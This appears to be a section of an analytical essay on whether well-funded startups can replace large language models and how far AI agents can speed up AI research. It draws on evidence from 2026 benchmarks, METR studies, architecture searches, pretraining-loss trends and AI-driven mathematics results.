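For a lab that wants to replace the LLM, the first real success would be demonstrating a system that clearly beats the best LLMs at something important, at a similar cost, in a test that outsiders can repeat. High valuations and takeover offers, such as the one SSI reportedly declined from Meta, are not scientific results.

Each lab would need different evidence to show that its approach works. AMI Labs could show a robot that handles unfamiliar objects and places after far less practice than a robot controlled by an LLM-based system. Flapping Airplanes could match a strong LLM after training on a hundredth of the text, and publish results for several model sizes so that others can see whether the advantage grows with scale. For Ineffable Intelligence, the best evidence would be a system that reached expert ability without human examples in a field that has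 no simple rule for scoring answers, since AlphaGo's successors have already learned without human examples in board games, where the rules determine who wins. SSI would need to show a model that keeps learning for months without forgetting what it knew.

These tests are hard to pass because LLMs keep improving. In late 2025, a lab's goal of making training ten times as efficient might have seemed revolutionary, but Magic has since reported a fiftyfold gain with the standard approach.

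A lab could also succeed without causing a change of paradigm. If SSI found a way for models to keep learning, frontier labs might add it to their transformers, as NVIDIA and others have done with state-space layers. SSI's investors could still make a fortune, but the method would count as an improvement to the LLM. This may be the most likely way for these investments to pay off.

### How much to read into silence

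None of the four labs with a billion dollars or more has yet demonstrated a rival to the LLM. Three of them are only about a year old, so the lack of one is weak evidence against them.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much silence should matter. Let p be the chance that a lab's approach is sound, and let s be the chance that a sound approach would have produced a public demonstration by now. If an unsound approach never produces one, then after a period of silence the chance that the approach is sound is

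p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose the chance that a lab's approach is sound, p, is 20%. In the earlier history of deep learning, two of the four successful methods were demonstrated within two years of the original idea. A lab that starts without the idea will take longer and may not publish what it finds, so 30% is a reasonable guess for s, the chance that a sound approach would have produced a public result within two years. If no result has appeared by then, the chance that the approach is sound falls from 20% to 15%. It falls only to 18% after one year without a result, with s at 10%, and to 7% after six years, with s at 70%. These inputs are guesses, but two years without a public result make little difference under any plausible inputs.

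A small lab's silence is even weaker evidence of a lack of progress because the lab has good reason to keep a promising method secret until it has a lead. If it published the method earlier, much richer companies could copy it. Sutskever has also never promised quick results. In the November 2025 interview, he guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

SSI's silence is a slightly worse sign than the other labs', because SSI is older and one of its investors had named a month for the release. Globes reported that several investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress. Gross, one of the three founders, left in 2025 to join Meta. All of this is weak evidence about the research itself, since people change jobs and companies miss launch dates for many reasons.

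Other signs would be stronger evidence than silence. If a lab published results at several scales and its advantage shrank as the models grew, that would be strong evidence against its method. A lab that began selling products built on ordinary LLMs would probably have lost some confidence in its original plan, even if it told investors otherwise. The most convincing sign in favor of a startup's method would be a frontier lab moving a large part of its own training compute to it.

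## AI systems as searchers for new methods

Safe Superintelligence has billions of dollars and only about fifty employees, so it can buy far more computing power than human research. AI agents may change that, because a lab can run as many of them as it can pay for. If agents can search for new methods, money could speed up discovery much more directly than it has so far.

### The research loop

A research agent works in a loop. It proposes a change to a model or to how the model learns, writes the code, trains a small model, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Human researchers do the same thing but write code far more slowly.

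Suppose a person takes d days to design and code an experiment that then runs for r days, and an agent does the first part s times as fast. If the agent also chooses well enough to need only 1/m as many experiments, it reaches the same result faster by a factor of

m × (d + r) / (d/s + r)

If testing an idea takes two days of human work and a one-day experiment, an agent that works 20 times as fast with human-level judgement (m = 1) is 2.7 times as fast overall. It could never be more than three times as fast, however quickly it works, because it still has to wait for the experiment. If it needs half as many experiments, it is 5.5 times as fast. But if the experiment is a training run that takes a month, an agent with human-level judgement saves only 6% of the time. More chips let agents try more ideas at the same time, but they help less when each experiment depends on the last.

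Agents therefore have a strong incentive to rely on small tests, but these would rule out a method that outperforms others only with more compute, like the badly built transformer in the earlier scaling example.

### How much of the work agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top figure at $23,000.

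The 46% figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all research. The success rate on longer projects could be much lower. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and nobody corrected mistakes along the way, an agent would complete it about 2% of the time (0.46^5). An agent would do much better if it could recognise its own failures and try again. That is easier when monitoring a training run than when deciding whether an idea deserves another month of work.

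METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how much people benefit from working with AI agents. In the pilot experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to an older model, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

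Full automation of AI R&D is still some way off. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do this, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. A faster fine-tuning script also improves the current paradigm rather than creating a new one, and the same is true of most of the work OpenAI's researchers give their agents.

### Choosing the next experiment

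*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on m, the judgement term in the formula. It separates judgement from coding by splitting the work between two AIs. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The first model then designs another experiment, repeating this until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

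There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and training language models. The 24 human experts in the study used the same coding AI and the same budgets, but had to design experiments and interpret results without AI help. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. A model's score is

compute multiplier = chip-hours the best human needed / chip-hours the model needed

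for the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it would typically need about 17 hours to get where the best human got in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier for the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

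The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. The best models' final scores, measured against the experts', have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. At these rates, efficiency grows by a factor of 16 in a year and the final score by a factor of about 1.8. The final score is probably more relevant to finding a new paradigm, since an agent can quickly reach a result that a good researcher would have reached anyway and still never find anything new. Models might get better results if their budgets matched the cost of the human experts.

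Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that a trend based on less than a year of model releases will continue, and that judgement on small tasks carries over to frontier research. They designed the tasks to have quick feedback and easily checked results, and the model is given the problem in every task.

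### Choosing the problem

Models seem to be worse at deciding what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Anthropic's test of this, uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

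*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave agents the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents identified broad directions about as well as people did but were far worse at identifying concrete approaches.

Results on *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* are weaker evidence about new paradigms than they seem, because both reward models for agreeing with other researchers, and a new paradigm usually starts as something most researchers aren't doing. A model that had recommended image diffusion in 2016 would have scored badly on a test like *IdeaTaste*, because hardly anyone published on it for the next few years.

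### Searches for better designs

Some research groups have used the loop to search for new network designs. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu et al., 2025) describes the best-known attempt, ASI-ARCH. Its agents looked for better forms of linear attention, which, like a state-space model, condenses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. They ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 chip-hours and found 106 designs that the researchers considered state of the art. At $2 per chip-hour, the search would cost about $40,000.

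Critics objected to the title, with some reason. The first tests used models with only about 20 million parameters, and with so many attempts, some designs will look good by luck. If none of the 1,773 changes helped and the test scores varied at random, the best score would still be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The researchers retested promising designs on larger models, which removes some of the luck, but even those models had only a few hundred million parameters.

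A design without ordinary attention would be a large enough change to count as a new paradigm if it replaced the current approach, but none of the 106 designs has done so. The agents also started from a known family of designs that people had chosen, so the result is closer to refining an existing alternative than to discovering a new one.

Other AI systems have made smaller changes with more certain benefits. The table uses examples from METR's August 2026 analysis, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*

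| AI system | What it improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve | A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Routine 23% faster, total training time 1% shorter |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | A helper model that speeds up text generation | Over 15% more efficient |
| Hiverge's search engine | Training a small image classifier as fast as possible | Record time cut by about 23% |

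These are all refinements, but they are worth a lot of money to a company that runs LLMs at huge scale, so labs have good commercial reasons to keep their agents on this kind of work.

In its August analysis, METR also examined whether AI had changed the overall rate of discovery. It had increased the rate for software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, reported 39 by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress, including chess programs and data compression. One measure is a public contest to train a small LLM to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total.

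METR found this puzzling, because individual studies had reported that AI could beat the record on every optimisation problem it tried. People may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, or the best algorithms may be secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A frontier lab's agents could already have found a promising successor to the transformer without outsiders knowing.

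### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has since published some of its private data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that better prediction drives most progress in AI, and reports how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives the results as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in a scaling law. A model with log-perplexity L typically gives the correct next token a probability of

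e^(−L)

if L uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The table applies this to the figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | A future model, from which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

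*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and just over five months at the new one.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from one larger model, almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

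The loss figures don't show whether AI researchers caused the acceleration. More compute alone could account for much of it. On the scaling curve that Wang and colleagues fitted for ordinary LLMs, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 18 times as much compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that would mean a training run of nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which a frontier lab can afford. This is only a rough guide, because their curve comes from small models and different text. Better data and better algorithms probably contributed too, and agents may have helped with both.

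The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that such problems explain the whole pattern, and they would have to be large to produce a sevenfold change in slope.

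If the acceleration is real, it will first make LLMs harder to replace. But Pachocki also thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in quick succession, as soon as 2027. Some of these could be new designs that replace the transformer, because perplexity can be measured for any model that predicts text, whatever its internal structure. But a world model trained on video and robot actions wouldn't appear on OpenAI's graph.

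### What mathematics shows about new ideas

Pachocki compares the possible avalanche with what has already happened in mathematics, which is the best evidence that AI can find new ideas. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems, the most famous of which is the Riemann hypothesis, by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

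Only about a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a machine can find by checking a huge number of cases, compared with a quarter of human results in the past decade. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) sees "clever new ideas" throughout the 372 papers that OpenAI released on a single day in October. They include a way to calculate Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer steps than the standard method needs for very large inputs. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, because the improvement is minuscule.

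A new paradigm would be harder for an AI system to verify than a new algorithm. A proof can settle the mathematical question of whether an algorithm is faster, but nobody can prove in advance that a new learning method will produce a more capable model than an LLM, so someone has to train a model with it to find out.

When most attempts in a search fail, the cost of checking them matters enormously. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI got 372 results from about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the results were full solutions. They very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of compute. If the failures cost the same, all the attempts together cost about $400,000 to $4 million. Lean, the proof-checking language, can then verify a formal proof for little extra money.

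| 4,000 attempts | Total compute cost |
|---|---|
| Mathematical problems, at $100 to $1,000 each | $0.4 million to $4 million |
| Training runs of 10^22 FLOP, at Magic's price | $100 million |
| Training runs of 10^24 FLOP, at Magic's price | $10 billion |

A well-funded alternative lab could pay for the middle row, but only a few companies could pay for the last one. A sensible lab would test most ideas on tiny models and train larger ones only for the ideas that did well. This would cut the cost a lot but bring back the risk of discarding a method that needs scale. The success rate might also be far lower than in mathematics, where people had already written down thousands of precise questions.

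Still, the mathematical results make it much harder to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. People now disagree mainly about how far the same ability extends to fields where testing is slow.

### Two forecasts of automated research

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why LLMs, which had memorised so much, had not "made a single new discovery" as far as he knew. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

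Ege Erdil, who helped derive the arrival formula used earlier, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that self-improving AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He has argued for some time that AI research depends on compute for experiments as well as on thinking, so a huge number of automated researchers would soon compete for the same chips.

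The loop formula can support either Patel or Erdil, depending on how long experiments take. Fast agents and good judgement multiply the speed of research when experiments are short, as Patel expects, but barely change it when training runs take a month, as Erdil would predict. The *TasteVal* trend favours Patel, because an agent that chooses better experiments needs less compute, which eases the compute shortage that Erdil emphasises. But the trend comes from tasks that fit on one chip, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no matching acceleration in the quality of the final results.

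Even if Patel is right about the timing, automated researchers might spend most of their effort on LLMs, as human researchers do now. In the effort-based forecast, only work on alternatives shortens the wait. If the amount of that work has been constant since 2017 and agents increased it fivefold from now on, the median wait would fall from nine years to less than two. Agents that only made LLMs cheaper to run wouldn't shorten the wait, except by accident or by freeing up chips.

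Labs looking for alternatives to LLMs may have to automate their search with weaker or restricted agents. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's usefulness for frontier LLM development, including work on pretraining pipelines and chip design. The company also keeps some stronger models for its own staff. The labs with the best agents have the most to lose if LLMs become obsolete.
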